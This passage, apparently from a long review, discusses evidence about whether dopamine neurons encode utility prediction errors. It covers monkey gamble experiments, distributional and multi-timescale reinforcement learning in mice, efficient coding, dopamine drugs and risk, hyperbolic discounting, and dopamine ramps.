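Under expected utility theory, the smaller amount in each gamble produces a utility prediction error of −½·[u(high) − u(low)], the same size as the error for the larger amount but negative. The drop in firing should therefore have been largest for the middle gamble. But the researchers found no significant relationship between the drops and marginal utility in the two populations of neurons, although 14 individual neurons showed one.

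Stauffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Dopamine neurons can increase their firing rate about five times as much as they can decrease it, so any differences between the decreases would be hard to detect. Alternatively, monkeys might experience a disappointing amount as a loss relative to what they expected, as some later versions of prospect theory suggest. Losses would then follow a steeper utility curve, and the curve measured with the fractile method would be the wrong comparison. Under the first explanation, the neurons could still encode a utility prediction error, but their limited firing range would obscure the negative half. The second would change the theory more, because utility would depend on expectations. A combined analysis of positive and negative errors did find a strong relationship with marginal utility, but Stauffer and colleagues advise caution because it ignores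 the neurons' unequal range.

The result for positive errors is also clearer in the population than in single cells. Of the 83 neurons, 27 responded significantly more to the middle gamble than to the other two. Chance would produce about four such neurons, so the effect is real, but the other two thirds of the cells did not show it reliably. Some of them may have responded the same way but had too few trials to reveal it, and others may signal something different.

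Lak and colleagues' results provide some independent support, since their monkeys had different attitudes to risk and the neural responses differed accordingly. But both papers describe two male monkeys of 13.4 and 13.1 kg, so the two experiments probably used the same animals. The two utility curves in the later experiment also had similar shapes. A stronger test would be to compare monkeys with clearly different curves and check whether the dopamine response peaks at a different amount in each.

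### Could scaling to the range explain it?

The steepest part of the utility curve was also the middle of the range of rewards the monkeys received. Sensory neurons adjust their sensitivity to the range of signals they receive, and some theories of efficient coding predict the same for reward. If dopamine neurons respond most sharply to differences near the middle of the current range, they would produce the pattern in the table regardless of the monkeys' preferences.

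To test whether the S-shape came from scaling to the range of rewards, Stauffer and colleagues measured utility again with rewards between 0 and 0.5 ml. Scaling should have produced a smaller S, but the new curve was convex throughout, like the lower part of the original. These choices are good evidence that the monkeys' preferences did not simply rescale, but ruling out rescaling in the neurons would also require recording them with the smaller range.

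Over longer periods, monkeys' utility curves do adapt. In *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2021) kept the range of rewards fixed for weeks at a time and then changed it. One monkey had 22 days of rewards up to 0.5 ml, 31 days of rewards up to 1 ml and 17 days of rewards between 0.5 and 1 ml. Across three monkeys, the utility curves stretched and shifted towards each new range. The adjustment was usually incomplete even after months, so rewards that were no longer on offer still affected the monkeys' choices.

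Scaling and utility are therefore partly compatible explanations. If a monkey's preferences adapt to the range, a neuron that scales with the range may also be following utility. But preferences take time to adapt, so the two explanations predict different responses soon after a change. Suppose a monkey is used to amounts between 0.1 and 1.2 ml and is then given only amounts below 0.5 ml. A neuron that rescales at once should become most sensitive near 0.25 ml, while one that follows utility should at first remain more sensitive near the top of the new range.

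Past rewards are therefore another reason, besides changes in thirst, to measure a monkey's utility and record its neurons close together in time.

### Values during choice

Stauffer and colleagues measured utility while monkeys were choosing but recorded the neurons when the monkeys had no choice to make, because the prediction error is not well defined when a monkey faces two options. It is unclear whether the monkey predicts the value of the better option, the chosen one or some average. Comparing the two measurements assumes that a reward has the same value whether or not the monkey chose it. Lak and colleagues defend this assumption by showing that each picture's value was stable across days and did not depend on which alternative appeared beside it.

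Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, avoided the gap by recording neurons while two monkeys reported, through bids, what a reward was worth to them. In each trial, the monkey had 1.2 ml of water to bid for one of three amounts of juice. It set its bid by moving a lever, and a computer made a random bid. If the monkey's bid was at least as high as the computer's, it got the juice and gave up the amount of water the computer had bid. Otherwise it kept all its water.

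Under these rules, the monkey does best by bidding exactly what the juice is worth to it. Suppose that is 0.6 ml of water. If the monkey bids 0.9 and the computer bids 0.8, it wins the juice but gives up 0.2 ml more water than the juice is worth. If it bids 0.4 and the computer bids 0.5, it misses the chance to get the juice for 0.1 ml less than it is worth. Bidding 0.6 avoids both mistakes.

The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and the dopamine responses varied with them. When the monkeys bid equally for different amounts, the responses were similar. Responses correlated significantly with the bids in 73 of 268 probable dopamine neurons, and the activity of as few as 20 neurons could predict a bid accurately. This links the signal to how much a monkey wants the juice at a particular moment, whereas a utility curve combines hundreds of choices. But bids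 in millilitres of water have the same limitation as Lak and colleagues' scale, since equal differences in water need not be equal differences in utility. The experiment also used only three amounts of juice and was not designed to reveal a curve.

### People, and weighted probabilities

Some evidence from human subjects comes from outside the Cambridge laboratory. *Reduced neural encoding of utility prediction errors in cocaine addiction* (2023) reports brain scans of people doing a task modelled on the monkey experiments. Their prediction errors reflected each person's attitude to risk, as utility prediction errors should, but were weaker in the ventral striatum of people with chronic cocaine addiction. According to Mount Sinai, the New York medical centre that publicised the study, the people with addiction had largely normal expectations but responded less to the rewards. This suggests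 that addiction can affect the reward term in the prediction error while leaving the prediction largely intact.

The 2014 gambles all used even odds, so they could not test how dopamine neurons treat probability. Stauffer and colleagues chose those odds because people distort them least, and because any distortion would be the same in every gamble. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2026), in *Full dopamine coding of basic economic subjective value*, have since studied both parts of the calculation in monkeys. They found that the population of dopamine neurons combined utility with *weighted* probability, in a way that closely matched each animal's own choices. The weighting made a crucial contribution to the signal. (*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* applies a related economic test to another part of the brain.)

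Probability weighting changes what "units of utility" can mean. Expected utility theory uses unweighted probabilities, so a signal that contains weighted ones is closer to prospect theory. Such a signal follows the choices animals make instead of the choices that would satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. A 2026 review, *Sense of agency and decision making*, nonetheless describes dopamine responses as broadly consistent with expected utility theory, at least for positive rewards.

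This distortion of probabilities is also a problem for the simple way of joining the two theories, because a standard reinforcement learner that receives utility as its reward would not produce it. The distortion could enter earlier, when the brain interprets a picture that represents a probability. Or the learning rule could differ from the standard one, for example by correcting positive and negative errors at different rates.

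## Where do attitudes to risk and delay come from?

In expected utility theory, someone who turns down a fair gamble has a concave utility curve. A reinforcement learner can turn down the same gamble even if its utility is linear, because it learns more from bad surprises than from good ones. It might also learn the whole distribution of possible rewards, and then its attitude to risk depends on how it uses that distribution to choose. A utility curve inferred from an animal's choices may therefore partly reflect how the animal learned. Impatience also has several possible sources.

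### Three ways to undervalue a gamble

Suppose a gamble pays 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise. A learner estimates its value V with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but uses one learning rate, α⁺, for positive errors and another, α⁻, for negative ones. A win raises V by α⁺(1 − V) and a loss lowers it by α⁻V. V settles around the point where the average rise equals the average fall:

p·α⁺·(1 − V) = (1 − p)·α⁻·V

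V = p·α⁺ / [p·α⁺ + (1 − p)·α⁻]

With equal learning rates, V is p, the average payout. If the rates are 0.1 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones, V for an even gamble is 0.333. A chooser whose utility is the payout to the power 0.631 has the same certainty equivalent for this gamble, because 0.333 to that power is 0.5. The two mechanisms give different values at other odds.

The third mechanism, *distributional reinforcement learning*, uses many parallel learners, which I will call channels, each with its own pair of learning rates.

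| Chance of winning | Certainty equivalent, power utility | Learned value, rates 0.1 up and 0.2 down | Learned value, equal rates | Learned value, rates 0.2 up and 0.1 down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.053 | 0.1 | 0.182 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.846 | 0.818 | 0.9 | 0.947 |

The last three columns could be three channels in one brain, one pessimistic, one neutral and one optimistic. The channels settle on values called *expectiles*, which generalise the average as quantiles generalise the median. With enough expectiles, one can reconstruct the whole distribution of rewards. An animal that relied on its pessimistic channels would avoid risk, and one that relied on its optimistic channels would seek it, even if both had learned the same distribution. This mechanism therefore lets an animal's attitude to risk change quickly, but it does not predict what that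 attitude will be.

The differences between the second and third columns depend on using a power curve. A utility of 2x/(1 + x) would match the learner with unequal rates at every value of p. To rule out all utility curves, an experimenter has to vary the prizes as well as the odds. If we add 1 to both prizes of the even gamble, the learned value rises to 1.33, but the certainty equivalent is 1.47 under the power curve and 1.40 under 2x/(1 + x). The learner always values an even gamble at one third of the way from the worse prize to the better one, and no utility curve does that for every pair of prizes.

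In the marginal-utility experiment, the monkeys sought risk when the amounts of juice were small and avoided it when they were large. This is evidence against fixed learning rates as a full explanation of their choices, because a learner with these rates would avoid risk whatever the amount.

Unequal rates account better for the choices that Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979. The same learner values an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 at 2,667, so it prefers a sure 3,000. But it values a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 at 444 and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 at 429, so it prefers the larger prize, as most of their respondents did. Unequal learning rates can thus produce this violation of the independence axiom even when reward is linear in money. But they don't reproduce the whole pattern of probability weighting. This learner gives a 5 per cent chance a weight of less than 3 per cent, whereas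 Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curve gives it about 13 per cent. Reversing the two rates would inflate small chances, but also large ones.

### Learning about slot machines

Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, compared curved utility with unequal learning rates as explanations for the risk preferences of 16 people. The participants had to learn what five slot machines paid by playing them. Two paid nothing, one always paid 20 cents, one always paid 40 cents, and a risky machine paid 40 cents or nothing with equal probability. In the scanner, 30 of each person's 234 trials were choices between the sure 20 cents and the risky machine. Most people preferred the sure 20 cents and a few preferred the risky machine, but individuals' preferences also shifted between sessions.

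On some trials only one machine was available. These forced trials reduced a bias that can make even an ordinary learner look risk-averse. After a run of losses on the risky machine, the learner undervalues it and stops choosing it, so it never corrects the mistake. If the learner overvalues the machine after a run of wins, it keeps choosing it and soon corrects the estimate.

Niv and colleagues started with a model with linear utility and one learning rate. Adding a second learning rate significantly improved the fit for 14 of the 16 people, while adding a curved utility function did so for only six. In a direct comparison, unequal learning rates explained choices better than curved utility for all but one person.

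The scans were less decisive. The researchers estimated each machine's learned value from activity in the nucleus accumbens when the machine appeared on a forced trial. People whose activity was higher for the sure machine than for the risky one also chose the sure machine more often, with a correlation of 0.60. If curved utility explained their caution, their responses to the sure 20 and 40 cents should have shown a matching curve, but the researchers found no such relationship. They call this null result inconclusive. The amounts were tiny, and utility may well be almost linear over 40 cents. The small stakes are also a reason to look for another explanation of the caution, given Rabin's argument that curved utility cannot sensibly explain it at that scale.

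The experiment included only one risky machine, which paid out half the time. The table gives the same value for both mechanisms at those odds, so the researchers could not check how the effect of unequal rates varies across gambles. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, later used the same scans to show that even gross errors in the assumed learning rate barely change the results of this kind of analysis. The main evidence for unequal rates here therefore comes from the participants' choices.

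If people do learn at unequal rates, the scans also don't show where the inequality arises. Niv and colleagues found no asymmetry related to risk in the accumbens response to wins and losses. They suggest that the inequality could come from how dopamine neurons fire or from how that firing affects other cells, since the processes that strengthen and weaken connections may respond unequally to rises and falls in dopamine.

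### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Recordings from mice suggest that the asymmetry may already be present in the firing of dopamine neurons. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested distributional learning, an idea from artificial intelligence, on recordings that Neir Eshel and colleagues had already made.

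In one task, mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, at random. Dabney and colleagues estimated each neuron's *reversal point*, the amount at which its response changes from a drop in firing to a rise. Under the standard theory, all the neurons compare the reward with the same average, so their reversal points should be equal. But when the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Reversal points estimated from half the trials predicted those from the other half, with a correlation of 0.58, so the differences were not just noise. They were not simply differences between mice either, because one mouse had six of the neurons that fired above their resting rate and five of those that fired below it.

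In another task, odours signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of water. Some neurons responded to the 50 per cent odour almost as they did to the 90 per cent one, while others responded more as they did to the 10 per cent one. Of 31 neurons, ten were significantly optimistic in this sense and nine were significantly pessimistic, when chance would produce about three in total. A curved utility function could shift the response to the 50 per cent odour, but only in the same direction in every neuron, so these results are hard to explain by utility alone.

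The theory also predicts that a neuron will be more optimistic, with a higher reversal point, if it responds more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones. Dabney and colleagues found this relationship. They then treated the reversal points and slopes as expectiles and reconstructed a distribution with several of the same peaks as the true distribution of rewards.

Distributional learning doesn't make utility unnecessary. A brain that learns a distribution of rewards still needs a unit for them, which could be microlitres, utility or something else. When Dabney and colleagues compared the slopes, they converted the amounts of water to an estimated utility scale.

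The cause of the asymmetry is unsettled. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022) proposes that it arises from how neurons normalise rewards, which would not require separate learning rates. Part of the diversity may depend on where the neurons send their signals. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions of the striatum in a decision-making task* (2020) reports that dopamine signals in the dorsolateral striatum had lower reversal points, like those of pessimistic neurons, but leaves open whether this is related to learning a distribution.

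### Does the striatum store the distribution?

Diverse error signals would do little for this purpose unless their targets learned different things from them. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, looked for such differences in the striatum. They trained thirsty mice on six odours. Two predicted no water, two predicted 4 microlitres, and two predicted either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal probability. The fixed and variable rewards had the same average, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of both.

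Across 13,997 neurons from 12 mice, the pattern of activity distinguished fixed from variable rewards. Two odours with the same reward distribution evoked more similar patterns than two odours that shared only an average reward. A decoder trained to tell one fixed-reward odour from one variable-reward odour also performed better than chance on the other pair, so it was not simply recognising smells. Lowet and colleagues found this information in the population as a whole, but they found fewer individual neurons whose firing followed the variance than expected from the neurons' responses to particular odours.

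The researchers then used a toxin to destroy dopamine neurons that supply the lateral part of the ventral striatum, on one side of the brain in five mice. On that side, the striatum still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odours, but it distinguished fixed from variable rewards less well. If dopamine teaches the striatum average values, as the standard theory holds, the damage should also have weakened the distinction between rewarded and unrewarded odours. Lowet and colleagues suggest that some dopamine neurons may have survived, that the undamaged side may have supplied the average through the cortex, or that learning an average may not require dopamine.

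Most neurons in the striatum carry one of two types of dopamine receptor, D1 or D2. In Lowet and colleagues' model, D1 cells learn more from positive errors and D2 cells learn more from negative ones. If the larger learning rate were twice the smaller, a D1 cell would value the variable reward at 4.67 microlitres and a D2 cell at 3.33, while both would value the fixed reward at 4. In D1 cells, activity for the variable reward should therefore be further from activity for no reward than activity for the fixed reward is, and in D2 cells it should be closer. The researchers found this pattern when they imaged the two cell types separately. Switching the cells on or off with light also changed the mice's licking roughly as the model predicted.

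These results strongly support the claim that the striatum stores more than an average. They are weaker evidence about attitudes to risk, because the mice's licking showed no preference between the fixed and variable rewards and the task gave them no choice. Other evidence does connect D2 cells with risky choices. In a rat study summarised on the Stanford Health Care website, activity in the D2 cells of the nucleus accumbens signalled recent bad outcomes and predicted the next choice.

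### An efficient code instead?

Dopamine neurons might also differ from one another because a varied set of neurons can represent reward more efficiently. In *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024) borrowed this idea from research on the senses. They assumed that each neuron has an S-shaped response to reward and worked out which set of neurons would convey the most information with a limited number of impulses.

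The best set of neurons has reversal points spread across the rewards the animal actually receives. Neurons with high reversal points should have higher maximum firing rates, because they respond strongly to only a few rewards and can use more impulses for each one. They should also have shallower response curves, because large rewards are rare and distinguishing finely among them is seldom useful.

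Schütt and colleagues tested these predictions on 39 of the neurons that Dabney and colleagues had analysed. Reversal points had a correlation of 0.64 with maximum firing rates and −0.55 with steepness. Distributional learning in its original form explains neither pattern. Both theories explain why neurons with higher reversal points respond relatively more steeply to positive errors. In the efficient code, this happens because their resting rate falls on the lower bend of the S-shaped curve, where the slope is increasing. The researchers adjusted the model to match the neurons' average properties, but they did not fit the relationships between neurons directly. The real curves were shallower than the model predicted.

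They also analysed recordings by Kathryn Rothenhoefer and colleagues from two monkeys. One cue predicted rewards clustered around an average, and another predicted rewards with the same average, but spread evenly over the range. In 31 of 40 neurons, the response increased more steeply with reward when rewards were clustered. This is expected of an efficient code, which is most sensitive to common rewards.

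Distributional learning and efficient coding are partly compatible. Schütt and colleagues show that a rule much like the distributional one can move neurons' reversal points to the positions efficient coding predicts, and they add further rules for the steepness and maximum rate of the responses. But the two theories differ on what the diversity among neurons is for. Under distributional learning, it helps the brain learn what might happen next, while under efficient coding, it helps the brain represent the reward that has just arrived. Only distributional learning gives an obvious account of attitudes to risk. Under efficient coding, the shape of a neuron's response may reflect how common each reward has been, so it may not directly reveal attitudes to risk.

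### Dopamine drugs and risk

If dopamine affects attitudes to risk, drugs that act on it should change people's choices. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Aquili and Lim, 2025) reviews studies of healthy people and finds that such drugs do affect economic decisions, but not in one consistent direction.

L-DOPA, which the body converts to dopamine, made people respond less to bad news about their future, including their financial risks, so they stayed more optimistic. This resembles a lower learning rate for negative errors. In the earlier example, cutting that rate from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the value of an even gamble from 0.333 to 0.5. But revising a belief after reading a statistic is quite different from learning the value of a slot machine.

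Drugs that act on D2 receptors have more complicated effects. Metoclopramide, which blocks them, made people more willing to wait for a reward that was more likely to arrive. Haloperidol, which also blocks them, reduced impulsive choices between sooner and later money. The researchers thought haloperidol had *increased* dopamine release, because some D2 receptors are on dopamine neurons and inhibit them. So even the direction of a drug's effect on dopamine can be uncertain. The effects of natural differences between people are also complicated. In a game in which players inflate a virtual balloon for money and lose the money if the balloon bursts, people with more available D2 and D3 receptors in the striatum played more cautiously and earned less.

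A drug that changes how often people make risky choices could be altering the utility of a prize, the rate of learning from errors or the use of values during a choice, and the change alone does not show which. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, by Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), separates these possibilities better, without drugs. They started from a theory of learning in the striatum and related areas, which predicts that a positive prediction error just before a choice should make people seek risk. People did become more risk-seeking after positive errors and more risk-averse after negative ones, even between options of equal average value. Neither a fixed utility curve nor changing learning rates could explain this. The result fits a momentary change in how people use what they have already learned, although the researchers did not measure dopamine.

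### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Standard reinforcement learning uses *exponential discounting*, which multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor, γ, for each step of delay. Exponential discounting never leads to a change of mind just because time has passed. Takahashi (2011), in *Theoretical frameworks for neuroeconomics of intertemporal choice*, gives an example in which most people do change their minds. They prefer one cup of coffee now to two tomorrow, but prefer two cups in a year and a day to one in a year. When the year is up, they face the first choice and want the single cup.

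With a γ of 0.4 per day, two cups tomorrow are worth 0.8 of a cup now, so an exponential discounter takes the single cup. Delaying both options by a year shrinks their values by the same factor, so the preference stays the same. *Hyperbolic discounting* divides the value of a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1.5 per day, two cups tomorrow are again worth 0.8 of a cup now. But when both options are delayed by a year, the value of one cup is divided by 548.5 and the value of two cups by 550, so the two cups are worth nearly twice as much as the one. This curve fits the results of many experiments on people and animals better than an exponential one.

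In *Influence of Reward Delays on Responses of Dopamine Neurons* (2008), Shunsuke Kobayashi and Wolfram Schultz showed monkeys pictures that predicted juice after delays of several seconds. Dopamine responses to the pictures shrank with delay along a hyperbolic curve similar to the one that described the monkeys' choices. Responses to the juice itself grew with delay, perhaps because the monkeys were less sure when it would come. These results support a link between dopamine and subjective value, but they contradict the single fixed discount factor γ in the usual equation for the prediction error.

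One explanation is that two neural systems compete. In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people who were choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The ventral striatum and parts of the medial frontal cortex were more active when one of the payments was immediate, while areas of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delays. The researchers proposed that the first group values immediate rewards especially highly, while the second discounts rewards steadily as the delay grows. Together they would produce what economists call *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, in which any delay at all reduces a reward's value by more than the steady discount alone.

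Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher disputed this in 2007. They offered people a choice between a fixed immediate payment and a larger delayed one, and used their choices to estimate each person's discount curve. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed the subjective value of the delayed payment according to that person's curve. If the striatum belonged to a purely impatient system, its activity should have fallen more steeply with delay than the person's choices implied. This account also explains McClure and colleagues' result more simply. Immediate payments are usually worth more to people, so an area that follows subjective value will respond more to them. Kable and Glimcher's result is better evidence about what these areas represent, but it doesn't explain why the curve is hyperbolic.

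### Many discount rates at once

A hyperbolic curve can come from many exponential ones. Suppose a brain has many channels, and each discounts exponentially at its own rate λ, so that it multiplies a reward at delay t by e^(−λt). Suppose also that the rates themselves have an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are common and high ones are rare. The average over all the channels is:

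∫ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

Integrating over all rates from zero upwards gives exactly the hyperbolic formula. As the delay grows, impatient channels soon assign almost no value to the reward, so patient channels provide most of what remains. If k is 1 per day, a reward 10 days away keeps 9 per cent of its value, while a single channel with a rate of 1 per day would leave less than 0.005 per cent. Each channel is consistent over time, but a chooser who averages them can reverse the choice about coffee.

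Other distributions of rates would also produce a curve that flattens with delay, though not an exact hyperbola. Averaging over people can mislead researchers, because a group can look hyperbolic even if every member discounts exponentially, at different rates. Averaging over possible rates can also make hyperbolic discounting look more sensible. Suppose a delayed reward might disappear at a constant but unknown rate. The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that if the possible rates are exponentially distributed, the chance that the reward will still be there after a delay t is 1/(1 + kt).

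Masset and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for such channels in mice and found that individual dopamine neurons discounted future rewards at different rates. A neuron's rate in one task was correlated with its rate in another, which suggests that the rate is partly a property of the cell. This gives the averaging account a plausible basis in the brain. It also offers another reading of Kobayashi and Schultz's result, since discounting can be hyperbolic on average even if no single neuron discounts hyperbolically. But the mice did not choose between earlier and later rewards, so the experiment could not test whether the spread of rates in an animal's neurons predicts how impatient the animal is.

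Takahashi favours a different source for the curve, which is how people perceive time. If a delay of t feels like ln(1 + bt), so that each extra day seems shorter than the one before, then exponential discounting of *felt* time at a rate a gives:

e^(−a·ln(1 + bt)) = 1 / (1 + bt)^a

When a is 1, this is again the hyperbolic formula. As with risk, it may not be possible to tell from choices alone whether the cause is a curve in perception or a mixture of channels. Neither account in its simplest form explains why people discount small gains more steeply than large ones, gains more steeply than losses, and food or drugs more steeply than money. If the channels and their weights are fixed, a given delay should reduce the value of every reward by the same proportion.

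### A map of amount and time

A brain with diverse channels for both amount and delay could represent how much reward is likely to come and when. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, call this *time-magnitude reinforcement learning*. Ordinary temporal-difference learning combines amounts, probabilities and delays into one number, from which the learner cannot recover them. In the new model, the channels differ in optimism and discount rate, so together they preserve the joint distribution of amounts and times. In a doctoral thesis that presents an earlier version of the work, Sousa (2024) decoded a map of future reward amounts and times from 450 milliseconds of dopamine neurons' activity. The recordings came from 43 identified neurons in six mice, with 17 of the neurons in one animal.

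A map like this would let an animal apply its present utility to what it had learned earlier. Suppose one cue predicts 4 drops of water and another predicts 2 or 6 drops with equal probability. To a thirsty mouse that values every drop equally, both cues are worth 4. Later, the mouse has drunk most of what it needs and has no use for more than 3 drops. The first cue is now worth 3 and the second 2.5, so the mouse should prefer the safe one. A learner with the map could change its preference at once, whereas one that had stored only the two averages would still value both cues at 4 until it had tried them again. The map would also let the learner adjust in the same way when it suddenly needed water sooner.

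The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), the Lisbon institute where the team works, reports that simulated agents with access to the map made better decisions when rewards changed or depended on hunger. A similar ability in mice would make the distinction between habitual and goal-directed valuation less clear, because a stored estimate would reflect what a reward is worth now. A version of the devaluation experiment could test this: mice would learn the two cues while thirsty, then choose between them when no longer very thirsty, before they could learn anything new about either.

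## Do dopamine signals carry something other than errors in value?

The distributional theories divide the prediction error among many channels, but each channel still signals an error in value. Other neuroscientists think that dopamine signals value itself, the likely cause of a reward, or errors that have nothing to do with value. Some of these proposals still measure reward in utility, while others give utility no role in the signal. The standard theory has an initial advantage because animals learn from prediction errors that researchers create artificially.

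### Making an error with a laser

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used blocking in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. Rats had 14 or 15 sessions in which a sound signaled that sucrose was available at a port. For four more days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound. The sound already predicted the sucrose, so the rats should have learned little about the lamp. In one group, however, a laser activated dopamine neurons for a second whenever sucrose arrived. When the lamp later flashed alone, these rats spent more time in the port than rats in two control groups. One control group had received the laser pulses between trials, and the other had dopamine neurons that did not respond to the laser. The difference was clear on the first of three test trials but narrowly missed statistical significance over all three.

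In two further experiments, the researchers replaced the expected sucrose with water or withheld it. Dopamine neurons normally fire less then, and rats gradually stop visiting the port. Laser pulses slowed the decline in visits, and some of the difference remained a day later, when the laser was off.

The laser might have made the sucrose more valuable. To check this, Steinberg and colleagues paired the laser with one of two flavoured sucrose solutions that rats liked equally. The rats still liked them equally afterwards. However, according to the review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, monkeys came to prefer a picture that predicted juice plus dopamine stimulation over one that predicted juice alone. The standard theory is consistent with both results, because an error at the time of a reward should raise the value of the cue before it, but not the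 value of the reward.

Neither experiment establishes what the animals learned. The rats may have come to value the lamp, or they may have learned that sucrose follows it, and either kind of learning would send a hungry rat to the port. Seitz (2022) observes that neuroscientists have studied the dopamine error almost exclusively in tasks where a cue precedes a reward and the experimenter changes only the reward's value. Such tasks cannot easily separate the two kinds of learning.

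### Dopamine that rises on the way to a reward

In 2013, Mark Howe and colleagues reported that dopamine release in rats climbed steadily as the rats approached the end of a maze. An animal that fully expects a reward should register no error as it approaches, so these *ramps* look more like value, which grows as a reward gets closer. They could also reflect motivation. Berke (2018), in *What does dopamine mean?*, points out that a cell receiving dopamine would then need some way to tell whether the signal is for learning or for movement.

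In a task used by Berke's laboratory, a rat pokes its nose into a lit port, waits, and then chooses left or right for a chance of a sugar pellet. Rats start sooner when they have recently earned more pellets. In one experiment, stimulating dopamine neurons with a laser as the port lit up made idle rats start sooner on that trial, cutting the median delay from 2.64 to 2.16 seconds. The same stimulation at the outcome made rats more likely to repeat their choice on the next trial. So a rise in dopamine can affect both present effort and later choices.

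A signal of value can also look like a prediction error. Suppose the dopamine level equals the rat's current expectation of reward, and a click announcing a pellet always raises that level to 1. Dopamine then rises by 0.75 in a rat that expected 0.25, and by 0.25 in a rat that expected 0.75. A researcher who measures only the change from the level just before the click will see exactly the pattern a prediction error would produce.

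Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, compared the firing of dopamine neurons with dopamine release in this task. They recorded 27 identified neurons in the ventral tegmental area and measured release in the nucleus accumbens by three methods. Unexpected reward clicks increased both firing and release. Release also rose as rats approached the ports, and was higher early in a trial if the rat had been earning rewards, but firing showed neither effect. Mohebi and colleagues conclude that mechanisms within the accumbens add a motivational signal to the one arriving from the midbrain, although they accept that neurons they did not record might supply it.

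Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, defend the standard theory by arguing that the error itself can ramp. Before the reward arrives, if value grows by a factor *g* at each step, the error is:

δ = γ·V(next) − V(now) = (γg − 1)·V(now)

If γ is 0.9 and value grows by 11 per cent per step, the error is zero. If value grows by 50 per cent per step, the error is 0.35 times the value, so error and value rise together and a normal approach cannot separate them. Kim and colleagues therefore interfered with the approach. Mice ran on a wheel in front of a virtual corridor that moved past at a fixed speed and ended with a drop of water. On some trials the researchers changed the journey:

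| Change to the journey | Prediction if dopamine follows value | Prediction if dopamine follows error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump forward | A step up to a new level | A brief burst, bigger for a longer jump | Bursts 2.25 times the normal peak for a long jump and 1.35 times for a short one |
| Five-second pause | No change | A fall to baseline | A fall to baseline |
| Double speed | The same peak | A higher peak | A higher peak |
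| Half speed | The same peak | A lower peak | A lower peak |

The pause is the weakest of these tests because a mouse might think the trial was over, and value would then fall too. The jumps and changes of speed are much harder to explain by value alone. Unlike Mohebi and colleagues, Kim and colleagues also found ramps in the firing of dopamine neurons, but Kim's mice were watching a scene that showed continuous progress towards the water.

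But a learner should correct a persistent error. In the example, temporal-difference learning would raise the earlier values until they grew by only 11 per cent per step, and the ramp would disappear. Defenders of the error theory have suggested that animals keep forgetting values or represent their position in a distorted way. Mohebi and colleagues object that ramps strengthen after just a few successive rewards, which a fixed distortion would not explain. *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control* (2026) proposes instead that values from a fast planning system train a slower, cached system. A reviewer of that paper objected that Kim and colleagues had already explained the ramps without a second learning system.

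Dopamine ramps also depend on the pace of the task. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that they appear in mice only when the interval between trials is short relative to the trial. *Dopamine ramps encode discounted future value on a moment-by-moment basis* (de Jong, Liang and Lammel, 2025) defends the value interpretation.

Dopamine signals could be linked to utility whether they carry value or prediction errors. In the monkeys' gambles, a value signal would rise from the gamble's expected utility to the utility of the larger amount, and this rise equals the utility prediction error. The dispute matters more for locating learned value in the brain. Measuring both neuron firing and dopamine release in the same animals during virtual jumps and pauses would help show whether release contains a value signal that is absent from the firing.

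### Learning backwards from a reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the idea that dopamine signals a prediction error. They propose that when something important happens, an animal searches its memory for the cause. Suppose a tone sounds 40 times in an hour and ten drops of sucrose arrive, each just after a tone. Looking back from the drops, the animal finds that a tone came first 100 per cent of the time. It can then use Bayes' rule to work out how often a tone is followed by sucrose, by multiplying that 100 per cent by the number of drops per tone (10/40) to get 25 per cent.

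Their model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), compares how strong the memory of a cue is when rewards arrive with how strong it is on average. If the memory is stronger when rewards arrive, the cue is a candidate cause. The model still learns by correcting errors, but these are errors about which cues came before the reward. Each reward moves the stored strength a fraction of the way towards the current strength. In this model, dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

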